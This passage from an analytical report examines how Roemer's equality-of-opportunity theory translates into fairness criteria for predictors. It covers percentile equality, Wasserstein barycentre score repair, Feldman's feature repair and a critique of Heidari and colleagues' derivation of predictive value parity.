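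[∫₀¹ m(π, φ)ᵖ dπ]^(1/p), with p no greater than 1.

Setting p = 1 gives the mean-of-minimums rule. Lower values of p give more weight to ranks with low outcomes. At p = −1, policy 3 scores 4.5 and policy 4 scores about 5.5, so policy 4 is now the better choice. As p falls towards minus infinity, only the lowest outcome in the population counts, and effort earns no reward for its own sake. Economists often attribute this last rule to Rawls, though Roemer calls it a bowdlerized version because Rawls applied his maximin to primary goods.

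Roemer and Trannoy reject Aristotle's view that reward should be proportional to effort as incoherent, because it depends on the units used to measure effort. Someone at the 80th percentile of effort has twice the rank of someone at the 40th, but may have studied only a quarter longer. They think the question of how to reward effort has to be answered from outside the theory. G. A. Cohen, for example, thought that large inequalities strain a community, and that this is a reason to reduce them even when they reflect only people's choices.

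Marc Fleurbaey, an economist with a rival theory of equal opportunity, defends a principle of "natural reward", under which the resources a policy hands out should not depend on how hard people try. If everyone had the same circumstances, the state would give everyone the same amount and accept whatever outcomes followed. Under Roemer's usual rule, the state would instead spend the money wherever it raised the average outcome most.

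Fleurbaey's principle can conflict with equal outcomes for equal effort. Suppose a pupil's future wage is their effort multiplied by what the state spends on them, plus 10 if their family is well connected. To make up for missing connections, the state must spend an extra 10 on a pupil whose effort is 1, but only an extra 5 on a pupil whose effort is 2. Its spending then depends on effort, which violates Fleurbaey's principle. Fleurbaey responds to such conflicts by weakening his principles until some way of ranking policies satisfies them.

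Roemer and Trannoy object that the principle often leaves the results to the market, and that markets aren't especially natural because they rest on property rights the state enforces. I think this objection is right but limited, and a ministry that has to publish a budget can't remain agnostic as they do.

Any objective function will reward effort at some rate, whether it is written for a policy or for a predictor.

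### One number for aversion to unequal opportunity

A government can also vary how much it cares about differences between types. Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, express this as a single number, which I will write here as a. They convert incomes into utility and take the average utility of each type s, Uₛ. If qₛ is the type's share of the population, social welfare is

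V = −(1/a) ln Σₛ qₛ e^(−aUₛ) when a is above 0,

and the ordinary average, Σₛ qₛUₛ, when a is 0. As a grows, the type with the lowest Uₛ dominates the sum, and V approaches that type's average. The number therefore takes a government from indifference about types to the minimum-of-means rule, with utility as the outcome. It never leads to the mean-of-minimums rule, because people's ranks don't enter the formula.

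In their example, 20% of people have rich parents and 80% have poor parents, and everyone earns either $1 or $2. Of the children of the rich, 90% earn $2, compared with 40% of the children of the poor. If utility is the logarithm of income and a is 0, this society is as good as one in which everybody earns $1.41. This equivalent income is $1.37 at a = 5, and as a rises further it falls towards $1.32, the equivalent income for the poor type alone.

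Wienand and colleagues show that raising a amounts to giving worse-off types more weight than their share of the population. The weight on type s is proportional to qₛe^(−aUₛ), so at a = 5 the children of the poor get about 96% of the total weight instead of 80%. When a is small, V is roughly the average utility minus a/2 times the variance of utility between types, so a determines how heavily V penalises that variance.

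The formula follows from conditions on a planner's preferences. One condition is that giving two equally large types each the average of their two income distributions makes society no worse. Another is that types whose incomes are the same in two societies do not affect which society is better. None of the conditions fixes *a*, and its value matters in practice. Income mobility in the United States fell substantially between people born in the 1950s and those born in the 1960s, but with a low, still plausible value of *a*, welfare did not fall correspondingly. Wienand and colleagues find few rankings of American birth cohorts and regions that hold for every reasonable value of *a*.

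The reward to effort depends on another part of the formula, not on a. When a is above 0, two ordinary-looking requirements force utility to be the logarithm of income: more income must be better, and multiplying all incomes by the same factor must not change any ranking. With logarithmic utility, policy 2 beats policy 1 at every value of a. The mean-of-minimums rule also ranks policy 2 higher, but for a different reason. If policy 1 gave 2 and 8 to the two halves of both types, opportunities would be perfectly equal and the mean-of-minimums rule would rank policy 1 higher. Wienand and colleagues' formula would still rank policy 2 higher, because on a logarithmic scale the low-effort half's drop from 4 to 2 outweighs the high-effort half's gain.

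## What percentile comparison does to scores and selections

Roemer defines outcomes broadly enough to include what an algorithm produces, such as a college place or a credit score. The most direct way to apply his theory to a predictor is therefore to sort applicants into types, rank them within each type, and check whether people with the same rank get the same result.

A college that knows only one test score per applicant has to compute ranks from that score, so it also has to accept the assumptions behind inferring effort from results.

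### Why equal percentiles mean equal shares

With wages, strict percentile equality holds exactly when every type has the same distribution. The same is true of any outcome that never falls as rank rises within a type. Ranks are spread evenly within every type, so vₜ(π), the outcome at percentile π of type t, is the level that a share π of the type does not exceed. Statisticians call this the type's quantile function, and it determines the type's whole distribution of outcomes. (If several people have the same score, a random draw can order them.)

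A selection has two outcomes, 1 for a place and 0 for a refusal. If vₜ never falls as rank rises, it is 0 up to some rank and 1 above it, so the college is choosing the type's highest scorers. If the college selects a share q of a type, the outcome switches from 0 to 1 at rank 1 − q. The switch comes at the same rank in every type only if q is the same for all of them, so the college must take the same share of each type, starting from the top. The equal shares are statistical parity, and starting from the top adds merit order within types.

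The bank that approved 50 of 100 eastern applicants and 32 of 100 western ones fails strict percentile equality. If it lends to the highest scorers on each side of the city, it approves eastern applicants ranked above 0.50 and western applicants ranked above 0.68. It therefore lends to an eastern applicant ranked 0.6 but refuses a western applicant with the same rank. The bank still satisfied equalized odds, and the two tests can disagree because only equalized odds depends on the true label Y.

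Statistical parity is weaker because it doesn't require treating people at the same rank within their types alike. A college could satisfy it by admitting the top fifth of one type and the bottom fifth of the other.

Strict percentile equality doesn't by itself require selecting applicants in order of merit. Andreoli and Lefranc (2013) point out that in Roemer's model, circumstances and effort fully determine a person's outcome. Other economists add luck, so that a person with given circumstances and effort faces a range of possible outcomes. They compare these ranges across types. On this approach, a lottery that gives every applicant a 20% chance of a place is perfectly fair, because people at each rank face the same chances whatever their type.

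Roemer's usual objective function doesn't favor high scorers either. Suppose a college has places for 20% of applicants, and the outcome is the chance of getting one. The function takes the worst-treated type's chance at each rank and averages these minimums across ranks. No minimum can exceed the average chance at its rank, and those averages have a mean of 0.2, so no policy can have a value above 0.2. Taking the top fifth of every type reaches this value, but so does an equal-chance lottery or taking the bottom fifth of every type. The college needs some other reason to prefer high scorers, such as wanting students who will do well or believing that effort should be rewarded.

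Some arguments for statistical parity start from Rawls, and Heidari and her co-authors also connect it with him rather than with Roemer. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich, 2021) reports that machine-learning researchers who argue this way assume that talent and motivation are equally distributed across groups. A contest that judged people only on those two things should then select each group at the same rate. The assumption is a factual claim and could be false. Roemer's argument doesn't need it, because ranks within types are equally distributed even if talent and motivation differ across groups.

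### What a selection costs

Suppose types A and B are equally large. Scores in both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, but the mean is 50 in A and 60 in B. The college has places for 20% of all applicants.

| | Single cut-off | Cut-off within each type |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score needed, type A | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| Score needed, type B | 64.5 | 68.4 |
| Share of A selected | 7% | 20% |
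| Share of B selected | 33% | 20% |
| Mean score of those selected from A | 69.0 | 64.0 |
| Mean score of those selected from B | 71.1 | 74.0 |
| Mean score of everyone selected | 70.7 | 69.0 |

With 1,000 applicants of each type, there are 400 places, and 274 go to the same people under either rule. The other 126 move from members of B, who score 66.4 on average, to members of A, who average 61.1. The mean score of everyone selected therefore falls by less than 2 points, even though the share of A selected nearly triples.

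The loss grows quickly as the gap between the types' means widens. If B's mean were 70 instead of 60, a single cut-off would select about 1% of A and 39% of B, and those selected would have a mean score of about 79.8. Selecting 20% of each type would reduce that mean to 74.0.

Someone from A with a score of 59 now gets a place, while someone from B with a score of 68 does not. For Roemer this is the right result, because the first person ranks higher within their type. A college that uses scores to predict who will cope with the course may disagree. Under the single cut-off, the students admitted from A score about 2 points lower on average than those admitted from B. With a separate cut-off for each type, they score 10 points lower on average, which equals the original gap between the types.

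### Averaging scores at the same rank

Some decisions need more than a yes or a no, such as when an employer uses a predictor to set salaries or a lender uses one to set interest rates. In these cases, strict percentile equality requires every type to have the same distribution of scores. Many adjustments would achieve that, including giving everyone the same score.

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, found the adjustment that loses the least accuracy. Suppose f is the best possible prediction when nothing constrains it, where "best" means having the lowest average squared error. Let vₜ(π) be the value of f at rank π of type t, and let pₜ be type t's share of the population. A person whose score has rank π within their own type then gets the new score

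g(π) = Σₜ pₜvₜ(π).

A person's new score is the average of the original scores of people with the same rank, weighted by the size of each type.

In the college example, a score of 60 in A is one standard deviation above the mean. The same rank in B corresponds to a score of 70, so the A applicant's new score is 65. A score of 60 in B is the median, which corresponds to 50 in A, so the B applicant's new score is 55. The two applicants started with the same score and end up ten points apart. Everyone in A gains 5 points and everyone in B loses 5, so both types now have a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 10.

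Everyone at a given rank must receive the same new score, and averaging the types' old scores at that rank keeps the average squared change as small as possible. Keeping people in order within their type also minimises the total squared change. The squared Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the average squared gap between their values at the same rank. The averaged scores therefore form the *Wasserstein barycentre* of the types' distributions, which is the distribution with the smallest average squared Wasserstein distance from them.

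This result also gives the increase in squared error from imposing parity, which equals the average squared Wasserstein distance between each type's scores and the barycentre. In the example, the increase is 25 because every score moves by 5. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), which builds on this result, describes the increase as the unfairness of the unconstrained predictor. A designer can therefore calculate it from the scores alone, before changing any of them.

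Chzhen and colleagues illustrate the formula with salaries. Suppose 20% of workers belong to a minority and 80% to a majority, and that at some rank the market pays the minority $40,000 and the majority $50,000. Under the formula, both earn $48,000. For one worker from each group, the employer now pays $96,000 instead of $90,000, and they describe the difference as the extra cost of fairness. That is right for the pair but misleading for the whole payroll, because among 100 workers at this rank, 20 gain $8,000 each and 80 lose $2,000 each, so the total doesn't change.

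The weights also move the smaller type's scores further. If a type makes up a tenth of the population, its scores move nine tenths of the way towards the other type's, whether they started above or below.

Roemer gave up equality as a target to avoid levelling down, and rank-averaging lowers every score in B. He would have little reason to object if the payroll is fixed. The lowest salary at each rank can't exceed the average salary at that rank, and rank-averaging raises it to exactly that average, so no other division of the money does better under the mean-of-minimums rule. But scores don't come out of a budget. Without a limit, a rule that maximises the lowest score would give everybody the highest score available, and the scores would no longer predict anything. Roemer's objective function can rank ways of sharing places or money, but a designer who applies it to scores alone has to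 add a limit, such as a required level of accuracy.

To use the formula, Chzhen and colleagues first train an ordinary predictor. They then sort its predictions for a sample of people from each group, whose true results needn't be known. The program finds where a new applicant's prediction ranks in their own group and averages the predictions at that rank across all the groups to get the applicant's score. A tiny random number added to each prediction breaks ties. The groups' scores come out nearly equal in distribution even if the original predictor was bad, so meeting this fairness standard doesn't show that the scores are useful.

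Chzhen and colleagues tested this on five datasets. In one, a random forest (a predictor that averages many decision trees) estimated the school grades of young Americans, with race as the sensitive attribute. They measured fairness by the largest difference, at any score, between the shares of each group at or below that score. This gap fell from 0.55 to 0.03, while the mean squared error rose from 0.055 to 0.070. When a random forest estimated crime rates in American communities, the gap fell from 0.45 to 0.08 and the error rose from 0.020 to 0.033.

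They stress that accuracy falls by a smaller percentage than fairness rises. This comparison doesn't tell us much, because a 27% increase in error and a 95% reduction in the gap measure different things. How bad the extra error is also depends on the labels. If past salaries were discriminatory, a predictor that departs from them may be less accurate only because it no longer reproduces the discrimination. But if a label records a real difference in what people can do, a predictor that departs from it is getting that difference wrong.

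### Repairing the data instead of the score

A designer can also apply the percentile comparison earlier, to the features the predictor learns from. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) do this for each numerical feature. They find a person's rank within their group and replace the person's value with the median of all the groups' values at that rank. With two groups, the median is the midpoint between the two values.

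In an invented example from Feldman and colleagues, women's scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, while men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both get 625. Feldman and colleagues call this the 95th percentile, though in a normal distribution it is nearer the 98th. The man gains 125 points, while a man at the median gains only 75, because the groups differ in spread as well as in average.

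With two equally large groups and a single feature, this gives the same result as Chzhen and colleagues' formula. With unequal groups the results differ, because the median gives each group equal weight whatever its size. The workers paid $40,000 and $50,000 would both get $45,000 instead of $48,000. The choice of repair matters only when the size of the number matters, as it does for a salary. It doesn't affect a selection, because any repair that keeps people in order within their type and gives every type the same distribution will put the same people in the top fifth.

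Repairing features one at a time can leave the types with unequal acceptance rates, which repairing the final score avoids. Suppose that applicants in type B rank in the same order on grades and test scores, while in type A the order on test scores is the reverse of the order on grades. After the repair, grades have the same distribution in both types, and so do test scores. A college that wants applicants in the top half on both will still accept half of B and nobody from A. Applicants with the same rank on every feature do get the same decision, but the types can differ in how often each combination of ranks occurs.

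Feldman and colleagues also allow partial repair, which moves each value only some of the way. Their target is a guideline from the American employment regulator that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate in the most favoured group. Under the single cut-off in the college example, A's rate is about 23% of B's. If the college moved every score halfway to its repaired value, it would select about 13% of A and 27% of B, still far short of the guideline. It would have to move scores about 84% of the way to meet it.

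The loss of accuracy in their experiments varied widely between datasets. They measured accuracy by averaging the share of correct predictions among people with each true label, so guessing scores 50%. In predicting who earned more than $50,000 from American census data, a full repair by gender reduced accuracy from about 74% to 72%. Repairing by race and gender together reduced it about as much as whichever separate repair reduced it more. But on German credit data, a full repair by age reduced accuracy from about 72% to 50%. So a designer can't assume from a small loss in one dataset that within-type ranking will preserve accuracy in another.

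### Equal rank as a claim about another life

Feldman and colleagues keep ranks because they want stronger applicants to stay ahead of weaker ones in the same group. In *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, Plečko and Meinshausen (2019) give rank a much stronger meaning by assuming that a woman who is better educated than 60% of women would have been better educated than 60% of men had she been a man.

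Their method follows a diagram of what causes what. In one example, gender affects education, both affect salary, and a lender wants to predict who will repay. Men are the baseline, so their values don't change. The method first replaces a woman's education with that of a man at the same rank. It then finds her salary rank among women with her original education and gives her the salary at that rank among men with her new education. The lender trains its predictor on the adjusted data. In the college example, with B as the baseline, the method would turn a score of 60 in A into 70, while rank-averaging gives 65.

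Nobody can test the assumption about rank, even in principle, because each person appears in the data as a woman or as a man, never as both. If women at the 60th percentile would have been at the 30th as men, and women at the 30th would have been at the 60th, the two distributions would look the same as if everyone had kept their rank.

Plečko and Meinshausen offer several reasons to accept the assumption anyway. Matching ranks changes the data as little as possible and keeps people in their original order. They also suggest that the other world would be hard to call fair if very successful people lost their high ranks in it. That last reason is moral, so it can't support a claim about what would have happened to someone, but it could support treating the woman as if she would have kept her rank. That is all Roemer needs when he compares Jack and Jill.

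Their guarantee of statistical parity doesn't depend on the assumption about individual women. It holds if the method adjusts everything that gender affects. If the assumption is false, though, a woman may not get the prediction she would have got as a man.

The method can also leave some effects of gender alone. At the University of California, Berkeley, women often applied to departments that admitted few people, which reduced their overall chance of admission. Someone who regards the choice of department as free can mark it as a *resolving variable*. The method will then not adjust it, so statistical parity may fail. Roemer would not normally make this exception. If gender is a circumstance, he attributes its influence on the choice of department to the type. Plečko and Meinshausen's option is closer to Barry's view that people are responsible for what they did, even when their background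 led them to do it.

### A contest on adjusted scores

Each of the adjustments above produces numbers on which people can compete directly. In their 2022 paper, Arif Khan and colleagues use this in a two-step procedure. The first step adjusts people's qualifications for their unequal life chances by ranking each person within their type. The second runs an ordinary contest on the adjusted qualifications. The second step therefore applies formal equality of opportunity, after the first has changed what counts as being well qualified.

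In one example, a college admits students on a single standardized score. Group A scores much lower than group B. By assumption, circumstances explain the gap and the groups don't differ in innate talent. A formal contest sets one threshold for everyone, which here excludes nearly all of group A. The two-step procedure instead compares applicants by their percentile within their own group. On this view, applicants at the 80th percentile of A and of B have made the same effort and should get similar results.

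Between these they place a contest they call "formal-plus", a term from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin. It also uses a different threshold for each group, but does so to correct errors in the test. If the test underestimates how well members of A will do at college, formal-plus gives them extra points. Suppose that in the college example the test underestimates everyone in A by 3 points and is right about B. If the college added those points and chose the best 20%, it would select about 11% of A and 29% of B, still well short of equal shares. The college can check whether 3 points is the right correction by following its students' results. It has no comparable way to check the two-step procedure, which would give A the full 10 points even if the test predicted everyone's grades perfectly.

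Arif Khan and colleagues compare the procedure with Rawls's view, using Alice from A and Bob from B, who stand at the same percentile. Both are admitted under either view. The luck egalitarian does nothing more, because the adjustment has already made up for past disadvantage. But Alice will probably have to work harder than Bob to do well on the course, so the Rawlsian also gives her tutoring and a scholarship. The 10-point gap among the students admitted in the earlier example illustrates the need for this support. A predictor that compares people by percentile can be used to select students, but it can't provide the teaching Alice would need to benefit from her place as much as Bob does.

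The luck egalitarian takes Alice and Bob's equal percentiles to show equal effort, while the Rawlsian takes them to show equal talent. But a test score depends on both effort and talent, and ranking people within two groups doesn't separate them. If Alice outscored most of A because she was born with a better memory, the two-step procedure rewards her for brute luck. Roemer can avoid this by adding IQ to the list of circumstances, as he does in his example with 128 types. The college would then have to measure IQ and rank Alice only against people from A with a similar IQ.

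## Deriving fairness criteria for predictors from Roemer's model

Ranking applicants by score within their types leads to statistical parity and doesn't use the true label Y. Someone who thinks a bank wrongs applicants when it refuses them loans they would have repaid needs a version of Roemer's theory in which Y matters. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) proposed one in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*. ("ML" is machine learning. The paper was published in the 2019 proceedings of FAT*, a conference on fairness in computing.) They argue that statistical parity, equalized odds and predictive value parity are special cases of economists' definitions of equal opportunity, and that the criteria differ because they rest on different assumptions about what people deserve.

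### From effort to effort-based utility

Heidari and colleagues' running example is a business that uses a predictor to set salaries. The predictor takes the place of Roemer's policy. Features for which employees aren't accountable, such as race, gender and perhaps postcode, take the place of circumstances. Employees are accountable for other features, such as education and experience. Like Roemer, Heidari and colleagues leave it to society to decide which features people are accountable for.

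In place of effort they put *effort-based utility*, D, which is what a person should receive given only what they are accountable for. For an employee, D is the salary that their education and experience merit. Nobody can observe D, so someone has to estimate it from the person's features, their true label and sometimes the predictor itself. *Actual utility*, A, is what the person gets as a result of the prediction. Both run from 0 to 1, and the difference between them is *net utility*:

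U = A − D.

| In Roemer's model | For a predictor |
|---|---|
| Policy | Predictor |
| Circumstance | Irrelevant features |
| Effort | Effort-based utility, D |
| Outcome | Net utility, U = A − D |

A predictor that gave everybody exactly what they should receive would leave everybody with a net utility U of 0. Real predictors make errors that help or hurt people, and U measures by how much. On this view, a predictor is fair if people who are alike in everything they are accountable for have the same prospects of gaining or losing from its errors.

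The mapping departs from Roemer's model, where effort is something people do, such as giving up smoking early. Roemer can rank people by effort without knowing what reward it deserves. D is the deserved reward itself, which his theory doesn't define, so a designer has to define it some other way.

### Absolute and relative effort

Heidari and colleagues distinguish two definitions of equal opportunity with an example about jobs, in which effort is years of education and gender is the only circumstance. Alice and Bob each have 5 years of education, Anna has 3 and Ben has 7.

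The definition they call Rawlsian compares absolute effort, measured here in years of education. Alice and Bob have the same education, so they should have the same job prospects, and an employer's sexism must not lower Alice's. The luck egalitarian definition, which they take from Roemer, compares people's ranks in effort within their own sex. Alice ranks first among the women and Ben ranks first among the men, so they should have the same prospects. Bob ranks second among the men, so he may get a worse job than Alice despite having the same education.

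For predictors, the Rawlsian definition requires that for any two types s and t, and for every value of d and u,

P(U ≤ u | type s, D = d) = P(U ≤ u | type t, D = d).

The luck egalitarian definition compares people at the same percentile π of D within their own type:

P(U ≤ u | type s, percentile π) = P(U ≤ u | type t, percentile π).

The Rawlsian definition is acceptable only if neither a person's circumstances nor the predictor affects D. The luck egalitarian definition allows both to affect D, because ranking people within types is supposed to remove their effect.

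The subtraction in U creates a problem here. (This objection and later ones in this section that name no critic are this report's own.) Under the Rawlsian definition the subtraction has no effect, because everyone being compared has the same D, so equal values of A − D mean equal values of A. Under the luck egalitarian definition, people at the same rank can have different values of D. Suppose each year of education adds 0.1 to D, so that D is 0.5 for Alice and 0.7 for Ben. If both get the same job, Alice's net utility is 0.2 higher than Ben's, which violates the definition. To satisfy it, the employer has to make Ben's A 0.2 higher than Alice's. Setting A equal to D for all four people would do this, and would put Alice level with Bob. The definition therefore rules out the result the example was meant to illustrate.

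A designer could avoid this by adjusting D first, so that people at the same rank in different types have the same D. Subtracting D would then have no effect on comparisons between types at each rank, so it would be unnecessary. Roemer compares outcomes at each rank without subtracting anything.

### Four criteria from two definitions

Different choices of D and A produce different fairness criteria for yes-or-no predictions:

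| Criterion | Effort-based utility D | Actual utility A | Definition used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy parity | constant (e.g. 0) | (Ŷ − Y)² | Rawlsian |
| Statistical parity | constant (e.g. 1) | Ŷ | Rawlsian |
| Equalized odds | Y | Ŷ | Rawlsian |
| Predictive value parity | Ŷ | Y | Luck egalitarian |

(Accuracy parity requires the average error to be the same in every type.)

**Equalized odds.** Put D = Y and A = Ŷ into the Rawlsian definition. It becomes

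P(Ŷ − Y ≤ u | s, Y = y) = P(Ŷ − Y ≤ u | t, Y = y).

Since Y equals y on both sides, we can move it across the inequality:

P(Ŷ ≤ u + y | s, Y = y) = P(Ŷ ≤ u + y | t, Y = y).

Ŷ can only be 0 or 1, so this holds for every u exactly when

P(Ŷ = 1 | s, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | t, Y = y).

Requiring this for both y = 0 and y = 1 gives equalized odds.

The bank that satisfied equalized odds illustrates the algebra. An applicant who would repay should get a loan, so their net utility is 0 if the bank approves them and −1 if it refuses. The bank refuses 20% of these applicants on each side of the city. An applicant who would default should not get a loan, so their net utility is 1 if the bank approves them and 0 if it refuses. The bank approves 20% of these applicants on each side.

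This proof is correct, and its moral content lies in the assumption that D = Y, which requires the bank to treat everyone who would repay as equally deserving and everyone who would default as equally undeserving. Heidari and colleagues warn that past injustice can affect true labels. If growing up in the west of the city makes people more likely to default, then D depends on a circumstance, and the Rawlsian definition's own conditions are no longer met.

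**Statistical parity** applies when everyone should receive the same thing, so D drops out and each type must get positive predictions at the same rate. Heidari and colleagues give the example of an invasive medical examination, which is worth 1 to a patient who has the disease and −1 to one who doesn't. Avoiding it is worth the reverse. They suppose that every patient deserves the maximum. But these patients gain from a correct prediction rather than a positive one, so A isn't Ŷ. Equal net utility then requires equal accuracy in each type, which a hospital can achieve while examining very different shares of each. A better example would have been a scarce vaccine that everyone wants and nobody deserves more than anyone else.

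**Accuracy parity** counts the prediction error itself as what people receive. Heidari and colleagues think this exposes the criterion's failure to distinguish an employee who gets more than they deserve from one who gets less.

**Predictive value parity.** Put D = Ŷ and A = Y into the luck egalitarian definition. What people should receive is now given by the prediction, and what they do receive is the true result. Because Ŷ has only two values, Heidari and colleagues reason that there are only two ranks of D, one for each prediction. They therefore replace "percentile π" with "Ŷ = ŷ":

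P(Y − Ŷ ≤ u | s, Ŷ = ŷ) = P(Y − Ŷ ≤ u | t, Ŷ = ŷ).

Moving ŷ across the inequality as before gives

P(Y = 1 | s, Ŷ = ŷ) = P(Y = 1 | t, Ŷ = ŷ),

which is predictive value parity.

### Two predictions are not two percentiles

Replacing "percentile π" with "Ŷ = ŷ" is a mistake. D has two values, but a type's members still occupy every percentile from 0 to 1, and the percentile at which predictions switch from negative to positive depends on how many members get each prediction.

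Suppose there are 100 people in each of two types, and the predictor gives a positive prediction to 30% of A and 60% of B:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Predicted positive, label positive | 24 | 48 |
| Predicted positive, label negative | 6 | 12 |
| Predicted negative, label positive | 14 | 8 |
| Predicted negative, label negative | 56 | 32 |

Predictive value parity holds because, in both types, 80% of people with a positive prediction and 20% of those with a negative prediction have a positive label.

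We rank the members of each type by D and break ties at random. People with negative predictions make up the bottom 70% of A but only the bottom 40% of B, so at percentile 0.5 the person from A has a negative prediction and the person from B has a positive one. The net utility of the person from A is Y − 0, which is 1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. The net utility of the person from B is Y − 1, which is −1 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. These distributions differ, but the definition requires them to be the same.

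When the types have different shares of positive predictions, only a predictor that never errs can satisfy the definition. At percentile 0.5, net utility can't be negative in A and can't be positive in B, so the two distributions match only if both are always 0. That means nobody in A with a negative prediction has a positive label, and nobody in B with a positive prediction has a negative one. Comparing the types at low percentiles, where everyone has a negative prediction, and at high ones, where everyone has a positive prediction, rules out errors for everyone else.

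Leaving out the subtraction doesn't help. If A = Y must have the same distribution at every percentile, people in group A with negative predictions must be as likely to have a positive label as people in group B with positive predictions. Applying the same requirement at the other percentiles makes a positive label equally likely for all four combinations of group and prediction, so the predictions must provide no information about the label.

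The proposition is true when every type has the same share of positive predictions, because the switch then comes at the same percentile in each type. But equal shares and predictive value parity together imply equal base rates. Unless the predictor is perfect, the proposition therefore fails when base rates differ, which is the case that made people argue about fairness criteria.

Heidari and colleagues could reply that "lower" and "higher" are the only ranks they had in mind. The algebra would then work, but comparing people at the same rank would just mean comparing people with the same D. Members of B are twice as likely as members of A to be in the higher rank, and nothing corrects for this. Roemer introduced percentiles to correct for differences of that kind. On this reading, predictive value parity follows from the absolute comparison, and the only reason not to put it in the Rawlsian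 rows is that D depends on the predictor.

### Can a prediction determine what someone deserves?

Setting D = Ŷ makes D depend on the predictor, and this dependence needs its own defence. Roemer lets a policy affect effort because people respond to policies, for example by working less because of a tax. But a new predictor can change D even if nobody behaves differently. If a bank switched to a predictor that relied on postcodes, many applicants' predictions would change, and so would what D = Ŷ implies they should receive.

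Heidari and colleagues admit that the assumption may sound odd, and defend it with the law on drunk driving. The law gives the same punishment to drivers who were equally likely to cause an accident, even though only some of them cause one, and which ones do is mostly brute luck. This is a good reason to hold people accountable for the risks they take instead of the results, but a much weaker reason to hold them accountable for a predictor's estimate of the risk, since the estimate can be wrong about a particular driver.

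Their other example, an online course that ends with a hard oral exam, works better. The teachers hold the exam every month, but a student who fails must wait a year to retake it. Students from two ethnic groups study in different ways, and a predictor uses records of how each student has worked through the material to tell them whether they are likely to pass. The prediction has no value in itself, so a student's gain or loss is the exam result, and A = Y. Heidari and colleagues think it plausible that students are responsible for their chances of passing, because the predictions are based on how they studied, so D = Ŷ. A fair predictor should then be equally reliable for both groups.

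I find the conclusion convincing, though it doesn't require a claim about desert. A student deciding whether to risk a year's delay wants advice they can rely on, and it would be unfair if a prediction of "you will pass" were less reliable for one group than for another. The case also differs from lending, where the prediction determines whether the applicant gets the loan they want.

### A moral reading of the impossibility results

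Equalized odds and predictive value parity conflict whenever base rates differ and the predictor makes errors. Heidari and colleagues trace this to different moral assumptions. Equalized odds treats people with the same true label as equally accountable, while predictive value parity does so for people with the same prediction. They argue that usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given setting, so there is often no moral reason to demand both criteria unless predictions always match labels.

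This helps anyone who thought they had to satisfy every criterion. Someone designing the exam predictor, for example, can ask for reliable advice without also worrying about error rates. This also turns a dispute over statistics into a question about what applicants should be accountable for, which people without statistical training can answer.

But answering that question may not resolve the conflict, because the two rows also differ on A. A borrower gains from getting a loan and from being able to repay it instead of defaulting. A bank might reasonably care about both, in which case neither row describes its applicants' interests. The impossibility result then still means that the bank can't have everything it has reason to want.

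### A measure without percentiles

Outside yes-or-no prediction, as with salaries, D can take any value. Heidari and colleagues consider the luck egalitarian definition too strict there, because a predictor would have to equalise net utility at infinitely many ranks. They turn to a maximin instead. Write vₜ(π, h) for the average net utility of people at percentile π of type t under predictor h. No single predictor maximises the lowest vₜ(π, h) at every percentile, so they choose the one that solves

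max over h of minₜ ∫₀¹ vₜ(π, h) dπ.

This is the minimum-of-means rule. They present it as following Roemer, although they list his usual choice, the mean-of-minimums rule, only in a footnote as one of two alternatives. They chose the minimum-of-means rule for ease of computation.

The computation is indeed easy, because a designer only has to average net utility over the nₜ members of each type in the data:

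F = minₜ (1/nₜ) Σ uᵢ, where the sum runs over the members of type t.

Training then means finding the predictor that maximises F while keeping its prediction error below a limit, ε. With suitable functions for utility and error, the problem is convex, so a computer can solve it efficiently.

Heidari and colleagues mention as a convenience that this measure doesn't require specifying D, because it compares only the overall averages of different groups. But for the same reason it doesn't use Roemer's ranks. A predictor could move utility from the person at the 90th percentile of a type to the person at the 10th, or the reverse, and F would stay the same. Roemer's argument about ranks therefore can't support the measure, though Van de gaer's argument about opportunity sets might.

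If net utility is A − D, though, the measure still depends on the average of D, which can give strange results. In the bank example, D = Y and A = Ŷ, so a type's average net utility is its approval rate minus the share of its members who would repay. This is 50% − 50% = 0 in the east and 32% − 20% = 12% in the west. By this measure, the eastern applicants are worse off, although the bank approves them at a higher rate. A bank trying to raise F would start by approving more people from the east. Roemer would not subtract anything, so he would count the west as worse off.

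### The crime experiment

Heidari and colleagues illustrate the measure on the Communities and Crime dataset, which describes 1,994 American communities by 101 features, such as average family income and police officers per head. They trained a linear model to predict violent crime per head, and suggest that such predictions could affect policing, property values and investment in a neighbourhood. They scaled the labels to run from 0 to 1 and reversed them, so that a higher y means less crime and a higher ŷ means less predicted crime.

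They sorted the communities into two groups by whether white residents were the majority, then invented a utility function for each. For a majority-white community,

u = (1 + 0.5ŷy) − 0.5ŷ,

and for the others,

u = (1 + 3ŷy + 2ŷ) − y.

In each formula, the bracketed part is actual utility and the part after it is effort-based utility. Effort-based utility therefore depends on the prediction in majority-white communities and on the true label in the others. Heidari and colleagues stress that they made up these functions for illustration, without deep knowledge of how crime affects residents.

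Their method maximised the lower of the two groups' average utilities, subject to the limit ε on mean squared error (plus a penalty that keeps the model simple). They compared it with a baseline from earlier work that maximises the average of ŷ − y under the same limit. This baseline tends to shrink the gaps between groups in the average size of over-predictions and of under-predictions, the counterparts of gaps in false positive and false negative rates.

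As Heidari and colleagues relaxed the limit on error, their method raised the worse-off group's average utility, but both gaps grew. Under the baseline, both gaps quickly fell to zero, but the worse-off group's average utility was very low. The researchers conclude that imposing the wrong notion of fairness can have a "devastating impact" on the disadvantaged group.

The comparison favours their method by design, because it maximises the very quantity on which they judge both methods. The more serious problem is which group turns out to be disadvantaged. We can rewrite the majority-white formula as

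u = 1 − 0.5ŷ(1 − y).

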